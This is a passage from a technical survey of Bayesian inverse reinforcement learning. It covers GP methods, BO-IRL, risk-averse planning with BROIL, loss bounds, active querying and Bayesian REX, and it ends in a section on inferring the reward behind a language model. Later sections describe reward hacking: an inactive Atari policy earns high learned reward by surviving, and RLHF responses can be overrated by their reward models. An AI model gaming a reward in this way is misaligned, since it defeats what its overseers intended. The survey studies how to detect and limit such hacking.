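In the corridor, values of 8.1, 9 and 10 give rewards of 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. One subtraction per state replaces the 66 sweeps of value iteration. Any function f is the optimal value function for some reward, so the program can adjust f freely. It scores the demonstrations by the usual Boltzmann formula, with each action's Q-value equal to the average of f over the states that action leads to. This requires transition probabilities only around the observed states.

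Li and Burdick represented f with a neural network or a GP and timed one gradient step, in seconds, on objectworlds of different sizes:

| States | Maximum entropy | Deep maximum entropy | f as a network | f as a GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 1.83 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 2,025 | 474.9 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 9,025 | 20,941.9 | 10,466.8 | 3.3 | 12.4 |

The programs used different software, so small differences in speed mean little, but at 9,025 states the GP version was nearly 1,700 times faster than maximum-entropy IRL. For the patients' movements, Li and Burdick estimated that 100 steps would take about a minute with the network and two to four weeks with the alternatives. They didn't run the GP version on these data because its results depended on the choice of inducing points.

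The drawback is that the prior now describes values instead of rewards. Small errors in f can become large relative errors in r. If the program estimates the middle value in the corridor as 9.3 instead of 9, the recovered rewards are −0.27, 0.3 and 1. The best policy hasn't changed, but the first two cells now appear to matter. In the objectworld tests, the correlation between the inferred and true rewards rose during training and then fell again while the likelihood kept improving. Li and Burdick suggested stopping training early.

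Their GP version takes the mean of f and optimises everything else, just as GPIRL does, so it provides no posterior over rewards either. Keeping the variance would have raised another problem, because the maximum in the Bellman equation makes Gaussian values non-Gaussian. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the obstacles to Gaussian variational inference in IRL, and later work on GPs over Q-values has to deal with it.

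### A Gaussian process over the likelihood

Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020), kept exact planning and tried to use it on fewer rewards. They described each reward function by a few parameters and put the GP on the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations as a function of those parameters. A low value means that the reward explains the behaviour well. Their method, BO-IRL, repeats four steps:

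1. Fit the GP to the rewards evaluated so far.
2. Choose the reward with the largest expected improvement over the best one found. Either a low predicted value or high uncertainty can make a reward worth trying.
3. Plan for that reward and calculate the likelihood of the demonstrations.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1.

The ordinary kernel worked badly here because it expects nearby parameters to have similar likelihoods and distant ones to be unrelated. In IRL, two rewards that differ by a large constant are far apart, yet they predict the same behaviour. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared rewards by how they rank trajectories. For an expert trajectory τ and a set F(τ) of random trajectories with the same start and length, they calculated

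ρ_τ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / [ exp(R(τ)) + Σ_τ′∈F(τ) exp(R(τ′)) ]

where R(τ) is the discounted reward along the trajectory. If the expert's trajectory earns 2 and two random ones earn 1 and 0, the result is 0.67. Adding a constant to every state's reward adds the same amount to all three totals and leaves the result unchanged. Doubling the rewards raises it to 0.87, as it should, because the maximum-entropy model then predicts more consistent behaviour. Calculating ρ takes no planning. With several expert trajectories, each reward becomes a list of these numbers, and the kernel measures the distance between lists.

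The next table shows how many iterations each method needed to match the expert's expected reward, with the share of successful runs in brackets. The road network is from Börlange, Sweden, and has 20,199 states. The drivers are simulated.

| Method | Coin-collecting grid | Road network | Continuous maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL with the ρ kernel | 16.0 (70%) | 2.0 (100%) | 51.4 (80%) |
| BO-IRL with an ordinary kernel | 30.0 (50%) | 9.5 (80%) | 28.0 (20%) |
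| Bayesian IRL (2007) | 630.5 (80%) | 98 (80%) | not tested |

BO-IRL needed about 40 to 50 times fewer iterations than the 2007 method in the two tests that included both. The number varied widely between runs, and the 2007 method succeeded slightly more often on the grid. These tests measured how quickly each method found one good reward, but the 2007 method aims to describe the whole posterior. It fell short of that aim too. Under a uniform prior, it concentrated on rewards near the true one and missed other regions that explained the behaviour equally well, several of which BO-IRL found.

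In BO-IRL, the GP's variance is a usable measure of uncertainty about the likelihood of rewards that haven't been tried, and more planning reduces it. According to *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, the variance was low in regions of high likelihood, where the search had concentrated. The uncertainty that the demonstrations leave about the reward appears in the predicted likelihood surface, as several separate regions of high likelihood. Combining this surface with a prior could approximate the posterior, but an error of 3 in the log-likelihood would change a reward's relative probability by a factor of 20. The search is also practical only for a few parameters. The grid and the road network had three each, and Balakrishnan and colleagues left larger reward spaces to future work.

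In Balakrishnan and colleagues' last test, a robot arm had to move its gripper to a target, and the unknown reward included how near the gripper had to get. After 11 iterations, BO-IRL had found a reward with a small distance, which captured the task. By iteration 90, it had found a reward with a higher likelihood but a much larger distance. The arm could now earn the reward almost anywhere near the target, and its success rate had fallen. They concluded that blindly maximising the likelihood can produce poor policies, and proposed that users examine the different solutions before choosing one.

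## 2009 to 2025: what reward uncertainty is used for

An apprentice that wants the best average result needs to plan only once, for the posterior mean of the reward, as Ramachandran and Amir argued. A program can estimate this mean from far fewer samples than it needs to describe the unlikely rewards at the edges of the posterior. The argument covers only an apprentice that is indifferent to risk, works in the same environment as the expert and cannot gather more data. In other situations, the mean leaves out information that the apprentice could use.

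### New environments

If the environment changes, replanning for the mean reward still gives the best result on average. But rewards that had the same best action in the old environment may have different best actions in the new one, as happened when a wall divided the corridor. In the earlier example with destinations A and B, an apprentice that watched the expert go to A three times and then went there itself had only a 0.2% chance of choosing the worse destination.

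Suppose a third destination opens, and the learner knows its reward is 1.5. The posterior mean for A is 1.36, so the apprentice now goes to the new destination. This is a mistake if the true reward is (2, 1), which has a posterior probability of 45%. The mean reward for A is the same as before and doesn't show this risk.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a similar problem, but used a reward function written by a designer as evidence instead of demonstrations. In their simulated "Lavaland", a robot is supposed to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The designer writes a reward that works well in a training world without lava, so the reward contains no reliable information about how bad lava is. A robot that treats this reward as uncertain evidence, and plans to avoid risk, goes around the lava in the test world. It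 did so even when it had no ready-made feature for lava and had to reason from raw observations.

### Caution

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways a planner can avoid risk, including maximising the worst-case reward, for each state or for a whole trajectory, and comparing each state with a reference point. Planning for the worst case can make an apprentice far too cautious. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) give the example of a robot that never crosses an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava.

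Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme. It averages the outcomes over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. Suppose a risky policy returns 10 under 90% of the posterior and −50 under the other 10%, while a safe policy always returns 3.

| Measure | Risky policy | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 |
| Value at risk, 10% | 10 | 3 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −50 | 3 |
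| CVaR, worst 20% | −20 | 3 |

The risky policy is better by the mean, and the safe one is better by CVaR. The risky policy is also better by value at risk (VaR), which is the outcome at the boundary of the worst fraction. This would be true even if the bad outcome were −5,000, because VaR does not depend on outcomes beyond the boundary.

For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of the outcomes at or below the value at risk. This definition fails for a list of posterior samples, where many cases can share one value. For the worst 20% in the example, the boundary is 10, so the definition would average every case and give 4 instead of −20. Brown and colleagues therefore use a form that works for any distribution. If q is the worst fraction and X the return,

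CVaR = max_σ ( σ − (1/q) E[max(0, σ − X)] )

Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

λ × (mean return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The user chooses λ between 0 and 1, and λ = 1 gives the policy that is optimal for the mean reward. With CVaR over the worst 10%, the risky policy scores 4λ − 50(1 − λ) and the safe one scores 3. BROIL therefore returns the risky policy only if λ is above 0.981.

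BROIL finds the policy by linear programming. Its main variables are the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's return under any sampled reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the whole problem stays linear. Optimising value at risk instead is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

BROIL's best policy may be random. With two equally likely rewards, one option might be worth 10 under the first and −10 under the second, and another option the reverse. Either option has a worst case of −10. Tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected return of 0 under both rewards, so it has a higher CVaR. But an apprentice that chooses only once still gets −10 half the time. BROIL guards against uncertainty about the reward but averages over chance events, including the policy's own coin tosses.

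Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on the problem of when to replace parts in an ageing machine. Under the prior, doing nothing had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high cost, which grew as the machine aged. They sampled 2,000 rewards and computed CVaR from the worst 1%, or 20 samples. The policy optimized for the mean never replaced anything. With λ = 0, BROIL sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages of ageing and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved CVaR with only a small loss in the mean.

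In a second test, one demonstration on a grid showed that the expert preferred white cells to red ones, but not by how much. The policy for the mean reward took a short cut through the red cells. BROIL's route depended on the performance measure, which even the most cautious user has to choose. When BROIL maximised the CVaR of the return, it took a short cut through a single red cell, because a long detour would greatly reduce the return if white cells were also bad. When it used the margin over the demonstrator's return instead, it avoided red entirely, because the demonstrator had visited only white cells.

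Both versions of BROIL outperformed maximum-entropy IRL and a worst-case method by Syed and colleagues, but the scoring gave BROIL an advantage. The test had no true reward, so Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same posterior that BROIL optimises.

The linear program took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 states. However, it takes posterior samples as input, and obtaining them usually requires repeated planning. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous states and actions and to unknown transitions by adjusting the policy with gradient steps.

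Brown and colleagues stress that BROIL does not guarantee safety. It can account only for the bad cases that the posterior contains. If a sampler missed the 10% of the posterior where the risky policy returns −50, that policy would appear to have a mean and a CVaR of 10, and even the most cautious setting would choose it.

### Bounds on an apprentice's loss

The owner of a robot may already have a policy and want to know how much worse it could be than the best one. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum answer this from posterior samples:

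1. Sample N reward functions by Bayesian IRL. Each is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the losses.
2. For each sampled reward, subtract the value of the robot's policy from that of the best policy. This gives N possible losses.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and read off a high percentile, with a margin for the limited number of samples.

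For 95% confidence in the p-quantile of the loss, the bound is the loss at position

k = ⌈ Np + 1.645 √(Np(1 − p)) − ½ ⌉

in the sorted list. Brown and Niekum ran chains of 10,000 steps on their grids, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves 495 samples. The bound on the 95th percentile is then the 478th loss, where a simple estimate would use the 471st. The bound on the 99th percentile is the 494th, so it depends on the two largest losses in the list. The formula treats the samples as independent. If the 495 samples were worth only 100 independent ones, the formula would ask for the 101st loss out of 100, and there would be no bound on the 99th percentile at all.

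Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids of 81 cells with eight types of terrain. For policies learned by Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method, the bound on the 95th percentile was above the true loss in 98% of cases. Brown and Niekum also compared the bound with an earlier guarantee by Syed and Schapire, and the table shows the average amount by which each exceeded the true loss.

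| Demonstrations | Posterior bound (95th percentile) | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

With these rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the earlier guarantee is still uninformative after nine demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as theirs is after one. Their printed formula gives about half that number, which is still far more than most experts would provide.

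Syed and Schapire's bound, however, holds for any true reward that is a weighted sum of the features, while the posterior bound also depends on the prior and the model of the expert. In this test, both were right or nearly so, because Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior and set β to 100 for optimal demonstrations.

In a test where the demonstrator chose a random action 20% of the time, a β of 50 gave bounds that were often below the true loss, because the learner treated mistakes as preferences. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were still useful. The 95% confidence in the formula covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for a wrong β.

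A driving simulation shows why it helps to weigh rewards by their probability. Brown and Niekum ranked three policies by their bounds, using a single demonstration of safe driving. For comparison, they calculated a worst-case bound, which assumes the expert cares only about the feature on which the policy and the demonstration differ most.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Posterior bound |
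|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. This driver prefers the right lane, whereas the demonstrator changed lanes at random, so the two differ greatly in how often they use each lane. Collisions are rarer and affect the totals less. The posterior gives little weight to rewards that depend only on lanes, because such rewards don't explain why the demonstrator avoided other cars.

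A robot can also use such a bound to decide when it has enough demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes robots that stop asking for more once the bound meets a target, either for their loss or for their improvement over an existing policy. In a user study, the robots reached the performance users wanted without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

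### Choosing what to ask

If the expert is still available, the learner can choose which states to ask about. The mean reward is a poor guide to which answers would help most. Suppose that in each of two states, one action is better than the other by 1 on average. In the first state the advantage is certainly 1, while in the second it is either 12 or −10, with equal probability. The learner picks the action with the higher average in both states, but in the second it has an even chance of doing 10 worse than the alternative. A reliable answer from the expert would raise the expected reward by 5 in the second state and by nothing in the first.

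Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active IRL in 2009 with a rule that queries the state where the expert's policy is most uncertain under the posterior. Each sampled reward gives a probability for every action in a state. The rule sorts these probabilities into bins and measures their spread by the entropy of the histogram, which is zero if all the samples fall into the same bin.

But the samples can agree on which action is best and still disagree about how often the expert would choose it. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) construct one state where one action is certainly better, by either 4 or 6, and another where the best action is uncertain. With β = 2, they calculate an entropy of 1 bit for the first state and 0.86 bits for the second, so the rule would uselessly query the first, where the best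 action is already known.

Their numbers don't quite support this. Advantages of 4 and 6 give the better action probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99999, which fall into the same bin in the ten-bin version they used in their experiments, so the entropy would be zero. Smaller advantages do cause the problem. If the better action leads by 0.3 or 1, its probability is 0.65 or 0.88, and the entropy is 1 bit again.

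In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum instead based the choice on the apprentice's possible loss. Their rule, ActiveVaR, uses the bound described above to calculate a high percentile of the loss from each starting state, then queries the state where this value is largest. The learner stops querying when the largest value falls below a threshold. If the loss is expressed as a share of the best possible return, a threshold of 5% means the policy is very likely to be within 5% of the optimum.

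ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than the 2009 rule on grids of 64 cells with 48 features. In a harder test, where only a few states were informative, asking at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss close to zero. Brown, Cui and Niekum also simulated a robot that learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a crowded table. It asked about the most uncertain of 50 random arrangements and made smaller placement errors than a robot that asked at random.

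ActiveVaR's weakness is that a large loss from one state may result from a decision made later. Suppose a first state has two actions, one earning 2 and the other −2, and both lead to a second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. With γ = 0.9, the 90th percentile of the loss is 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the apprentice is equally likely to start in either state, a reliable answer about the first reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas one about the second would reduce it to 1. Bajgar and colleagues, who devised this example, still regard ActiveVaR as a strong method.

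### Questions that give the most information

The learner can also choose the question with the largest expected information gain. This is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward. If two rewards are equally likely and the expert would choose an action with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the reward would leave 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits.

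The subtraction is essential. Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) proposed a rule that uses only the entropy of the predicted actions. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can't leave and where all five actions have the same effect. The expert's choice there has the maximum entropy, 2.32 bits, so a learner using this rule queried the jail every time and learned nothing. The information gain from querying the jail is zero, because knowing the reward wouldn't make the choice any more predictable. With the rules based on information gain, the learner found an optimal policy within ten questions in all 16 runs.

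Calculating the gain can take a lot of computation. In Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, the robot shows the user a short trajectory, and the user divides it into good and bad segments. This often takes less effort than demonstrating the right action at every step. To estimate the gain from each label, the program runs two MCMC chains for every candidate state and action, and it plans at every step of each chain. In the comparison by Brown, Cui and Niekum, this method learned more from each question than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. Cui and Niekum also found that the method worked better as evidence accumulated, because its estimates are accurate only if the current posterior is.

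Bajgar and colleagues avoid the extra chains by calculating the gain from the posterior samples they already have. For apprenticeship learning, they want a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy, meaning one whose expected return has a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ of being within ε of the best possible.

An apprentice that asks questions only to reduce uncertainty about its policy's total loss can miss useful ones. Suppose it can take a safe action worth 0 or choose between two others, one worth 50 and the other −100, without knowing which is which. It takes the safe action and knows that it is losing exactly 50. Because the loss is certain, it would never ask which action is worth 50, even though the answer could eliminate the loss.

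Their rule, PAC-EIG, therefore compares the apprentice's action in each state with every alternative separately. It classifies the apprentice's action as correct if the alternative is no better, approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than ε(1−γ), and incorrect otherwise. If the loss at every step is less than ε(1−γ), the total loss is less than ε. The rule then chooses the question expected to reveal the most about these classifications.

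Bajgar and colleagues prove that, until the policy meets the PAC condition, there is always a question with at least a minimum expected gain. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the learner must eventually succeed, so the rule can't get stuck as it would in the jail. This was the first such guarantee for active IRL with an imperfect expert. For a grid of 100 cells with five actions, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion, which is no guide to how many questions a user should expect.

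In the experiment on grids of this size, a version of the rule that weights each state by how often the apprentice expects to visit it met the condition within 50 questions and reached zero loss. The weighting helped because there were only two possible starting cells. Without it, PAC-EIG did about as well as ActiveVaR. On 64-cell grids where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the information-based rules, so the simpler method loses little when every state matters.

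Almost all the computing time in these experiments went into estimating the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues reran MCMC from the start after every answer, which took from five seconds on the simplest grid to about five minutes on the 100-cell grids. At five minutes per answer, an expert answering 150 questions would wait more than 12 hours. The team also tried Chan and van der Schaar's faster variational method but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions. If the posterior is too narrow, ActiveVaR can also underestimate the largest possible loss and stop asking questions while the policy is still unsafe.

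## 2019 to 2026: comparisons in place of planning, from Atari to language models

Much of the computation in Bayesian IRL goes into evaluating actions that the expert rejected, because a demonstration records only the action the expert took. If a person instead picks the better of two complete trajectories, the data contain both alternatives, and the program only has to add up the candidate reward along each.

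### A likelihood without planning

The usual model of such judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ_j to trajectory τ_i as

P(τ_j ≻ τ_i | R) = exp(βR(τ_j)) / [ exp(βR(τ_i)) + exp(βR(τ_j)) ]

where R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory. The formula has the same shape as the 2007 likelihood, with total rewards in place of Q*-values and two trajectories in place of the available actions. But β now describes the reliability of the person who compares, so neither trajectory has to come from an expert.

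The comparison depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' total rewards. Adding a constant to every state's reward leaves that difference unchanged if the trajectories have the same length. If one is 100 steps longer, the difference shifts by 100 times the constant, so comparisons between trajectories of different lengths carry information about the constant. This matters in Atari games, where better players tend to last longer.

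*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) introduced Bayesian REX, for "reward extrapolation", which combines this likelihood with MCMC. The method builds on T-REX, which fits a neural network to ranked demonstrations and returns a single reward function. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) improved the features and tested the method more widely.

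Changing the likelihood removes the planning, but a large reward network would still make sampling slow. With 12 demonstrations of 1,000 frames each, every proposal would require 12,000 passes through the network. Bayesian REX therefore trains the network first and then freezes all of it except the last layer. The frozen part turns each state into k features φ(s), and the reward is their weighted sum, w·φ(s). The weights are the same in every state, so they come out of the sum over a trajectory:

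R(τ) = Σ_s w·φ(s) = w·Σ_s φ(s) = w·Φ_τ

The feature sums Φ_τ don't depend on w, so the program computes them once. Each proposal then takes one dot product per demonstration. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, that is 768 multiplications.

For example, suppose trajectory A has feature sums (3, 1), trajectory B has (1, 4), and a person prefers B. With weights (0.8, 0.6), the totals are 3.0 for A and 3.2 for B, and the preference has probability 0.55. If the walk proposes (0.6, 0.8), the totals become 2.6 and 3.8 and the probability rises to 0.77, so with a uniform prior the program accepts the new weights.

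Running 100,000 sampling steps took about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimate that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample, because each sample requires training a game-playing agent. The five minutes exclude the time to train the features, and a user who wants a policy still has to train one agent at the end.

### Where the features come from

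In 2019, Brown and Niekum took their features from networks that T-REX had trained on the rankings alone. The resulting posterior ranked policies poorly in some games, and they suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings. The 2020 version added four training tasks that need no labels: predicting the action taken between two frames, predicting the next frame's features, estimating how many steps separate two frames, and reconstructing the image.

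Learning good features still required the rankings. With features trained on the four new tasks alone, agents scored under 200 points in Beam Rider and zero in Enduro, a car-racing game. Adding the new tasks to the rankings raised scores in Beam Rider but lowered them in Space Invaders. The same 12 ranked demonstrations therefore train the features and then update the posterior over the weights, so a posterior that takes the features as given is likely to be too narrow.

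### Results on five games

The 12 demonstrations came from partly trained agents. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by true game score, which gave 66 pairs, and hid the scores from the learner. They ran 200,000 MCMC steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th, which left 9,750 sampled rewards. They then trained one agent on the posterior mean and another on the MAP estimate. They compared both agents with published results for T-REX and GAIL, a method that trains an agent to behave indistinguishably from the demonstrator. GAIL can't use rankings, so it received ten demonstrations about as good as the best of the 12.

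| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | MAP | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

Both Bayesian REX agents beat the best demonstration in every game. This is possible because a ranking shows the direction of improvement, and an agent can go further in that direction than any demonstrator did. The posterior-mean agent beat T-REX in three of the five games. The mean also did better than the MAP estimate in three games, but the MAP estimate had done better in four of the same five in 2019, so the old dispute between them is still unsettled.

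The rankings came from the game scores, so they contained no mistakes. With human rankings, the posterior would probably be overconfident, because a person who misjudged one demonstration could put up to 11 pairs in the wrong order, but the likelihood treats the 66 labels as independent.

Brown and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary Bayesian IRL on 100 random grids of 36 cells each, which were small enough to plan on. The table gives the average policy loss.

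| Demonstrations | Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | Bayesian REX, ranked random trajectories | Bayesian IRL, random trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.044 | 1.779 | 3.512 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.421 | 3.319 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 2.791 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 3.158 |

Two optimal demonstrations were nearly enough for Bayesian IRL, because planning compares each demonstrated action with all the alternatives, while two ranked trajectories give Bayesian REX only one comparison. From ten demonstrations onwards the two methods performed about equally well, although Bayesian REX used only random trajectories. Bayesian IRL failed on the random trajectories because it did not use the ranking and its β of 50 meant that it treated random moves as nearly perfect choices. A variant that could learn from good and bad examples did better, but its lowest loss with 20 ranked demonstrations was 0.843,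 against 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

When only optimal demonstrations were available, Brown and colleagues generated random trajectories and labelled them as worse. These comparisons give little information about which of two good policies is better, and Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.034 after 30 demonstrations, more than five times that of Bayesian IRL.

### Bounds that caught some reward hacking

Evaluating a policy also takes little computation when the reward is linear in fixed features. The program runs the policy 100 times and averages the feature sums. The policy's expected return under each reward sampled from the posterior is then a single dot product, and the fifth percentile of these returns serves as a lower bound. Earlier bounds on an apprentice's loss compared the apprentice with the best policy for each sampled reward, which required planning. Bounding the return avoids this, but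 doesn't show how much better another policy could be. The learned rewards also have an arbitrary scale, so the bounds are useful for ranking policies but not for predicting their scores.

Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on agents at different stages of training and on a policy that does nothing. In some games, doing nothing lets the player survive until the emulator stops the game. The next table shows the two policies in three games, along with the agent that Bayesian REX trained for Breakout.

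| Game and policy | Steps | True score | Predicted mean | Fifth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained agent | 2,965 | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 99,994 | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, partly trained agent | 1,021 | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 7,000 | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, agent for the MAP reward | 8,780 | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
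| Seaquest, partly trained agent | 2,265 | 887.6 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 99,994 | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

A policy that does nothing has a higher predicted mean than the partly trained agent in all three games. A reward that is slightly positive at every step explains the rankings well, and a policy can exploit it by surviving without playing. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high learned reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

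The fifth percentile revealed the hack in Beam Rider and Breakout but not in Seaquest, where even the pessimistic samples rewarded survival. Such a bound can reveal a hack only if the posterior contains rewards that score it differently. Longer episodes magnify the difference, and the −1,557 in Beam Rider comes to only −0.016 per step.

In Breakout, the bound indicated the most risk for the best policy. None of the demonstrations had scored more than 32, so the learner had no evidence about whether hitting the upper layers of bricks was good. Brown and colleagues then added two ranked trajectories, placing the successful agent at the top and the inactive one at the bottom. The bounds changed to 289.1 for the successful agent and −13.5 for the inactive one. In Seaquest, adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing lowered that policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2. The bounds helped decide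 what to compare next, but someone first had to think of the inactive policy in Seaquest.

Survival time also distorted the predicted returns for human play. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a shelter and never fired had a predicted return of 83.0 despite scoring no points, while a player who scored 315 points by shooting every other column had a predicted return of 56.2. Restricting the comparison to the first 600 steps of each game put the two players in the right order.

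Two common substitutes for a posterior failed in different ways. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to produce varied predictions, did not flag the inactive policy in three games. An ensemble of five T-REX networks flagged it in Seaquest, but in Beam Rider it gave the most advanced partly trained agent a lower bound than it gave the least advanced one.

The posterior in Bayesian REX covers only the 64 weights of the last layer. If two states have the same frozen features, every sampled reward assigns them the same value, so the bound does not reflect any difference between them that matters to the user.

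### Gaussian processes fitted to comparisons

Collecting comparisons also takes effort, since each answer provides at most one bit of information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by choosing which questions to ask, and replaces the weighted sum of features with a GP. In its example, a robot arm plays mini-golf with eight targets of different value. Two features, the speed and angle of the shot, describe each trajectory. A weighted sum would always rank an extreme shot highest, so it couldn't represent a preference for a target in the middle.

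Their likelihood is the Gaussian one that Qiao and Beling had used for preferences between actions, now applied to the rewards of whole trajectories. Since comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every trajectory's reward, they fix the reward at zero for an arbitrary reference point c. The kernel becomes

k(x,y) = exp(−θ‖x − y‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − c‖² − θ‖y − c‖²)

The variance is zero at c and grows with distance from it. With θ = 1, the variance is 0.39 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.86 at a distance of 1.

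The posterior is no longer Gaussian after a comparison, so Bıyık and colleagues apply a Laplace approximation to it. Suppose the difference in reward between two trajectories has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise in the person's answer also has a variance of 1. After one answer, the approximation gives the difference a mean of 0.51 and a variance of 0.66. The exact values are 0.56 and 0.68, so the approximation is close in this case. Unlike GPIRL, the method keeps the covariance, so it measures uncertainty about the reward.

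For each question, the program looks for the pair of trajectories with the largest expected information gain, a criterion that also favours questions the person can answer easily. In simulations and a user study with the mini-golf robot, Bıyık and colleagues found that their method needed less data than several alternatives.

The method works only with a small number of trajectory features. It also assigns a reward to a whole trajectory instead of to each state, so a planner can't apply the Bellman equation and has to search over complete trajectories.

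### Bayesian reward models for language models

Comparisons became the standard data for training language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. This can lead to responses that the reward model overrates, much as the learned reward overrated the inactive policy in Seaquest.

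A reward model that represents its own uncertainty could reduce this problem, because overrated responses often differ from those that people compared. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites two precursors from 2024. Yang and colleagues trained Bayesian reward models to limit over-optimisation, and Melo and colleagues used Bayesian active learning to choose which comparisons to collect.

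Work of this kind continued in 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* has the same aim as Yang and colleagues' work, while *X-KD* adapts AVRIL, a variational form of Bayesian IRL, to train one language model from another. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* covers rewards for the separate steps of a model's reasoning. Ideally, the score of a partial solution would be an average over every plausible reward function, weighted by posterior probability. That average is intractable, so the method uses a weighted sum over a small ensemble of reward models. This is practical for large networks, but it includes only the reward functions that the ensemble's members represent.

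### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues reversed the problem by starting from an already trained language model and trying to infer the reward behind its behaviour. They presented an extended version of this work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

They treat each response as a single decision. The prompt is the state, the completion is the action, and nothing follows. The Q*-value of a completion is then simply its reward, so there is nothing to plan. The data are pairs of completions of the same prompt, one from the fine-tuned model (o⁺) and one from the model before fine-tuning (o⁻). The reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(o), where φ(o) averages the language model's own frozen internal representations of the text. The likelihood of each pair is

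P(o⁺ ≻ o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

which is the Bradley–Terry model in another form.

Nobody actually compares the two completions, so the use of this formula needs a reason. The usual RLHF objective supplies one. It maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight κ, for moving away from the original model π_B. Its exact solution is

π_E(o|p) = π_B(o|p) exp(R(o)/κ) / Z(p)

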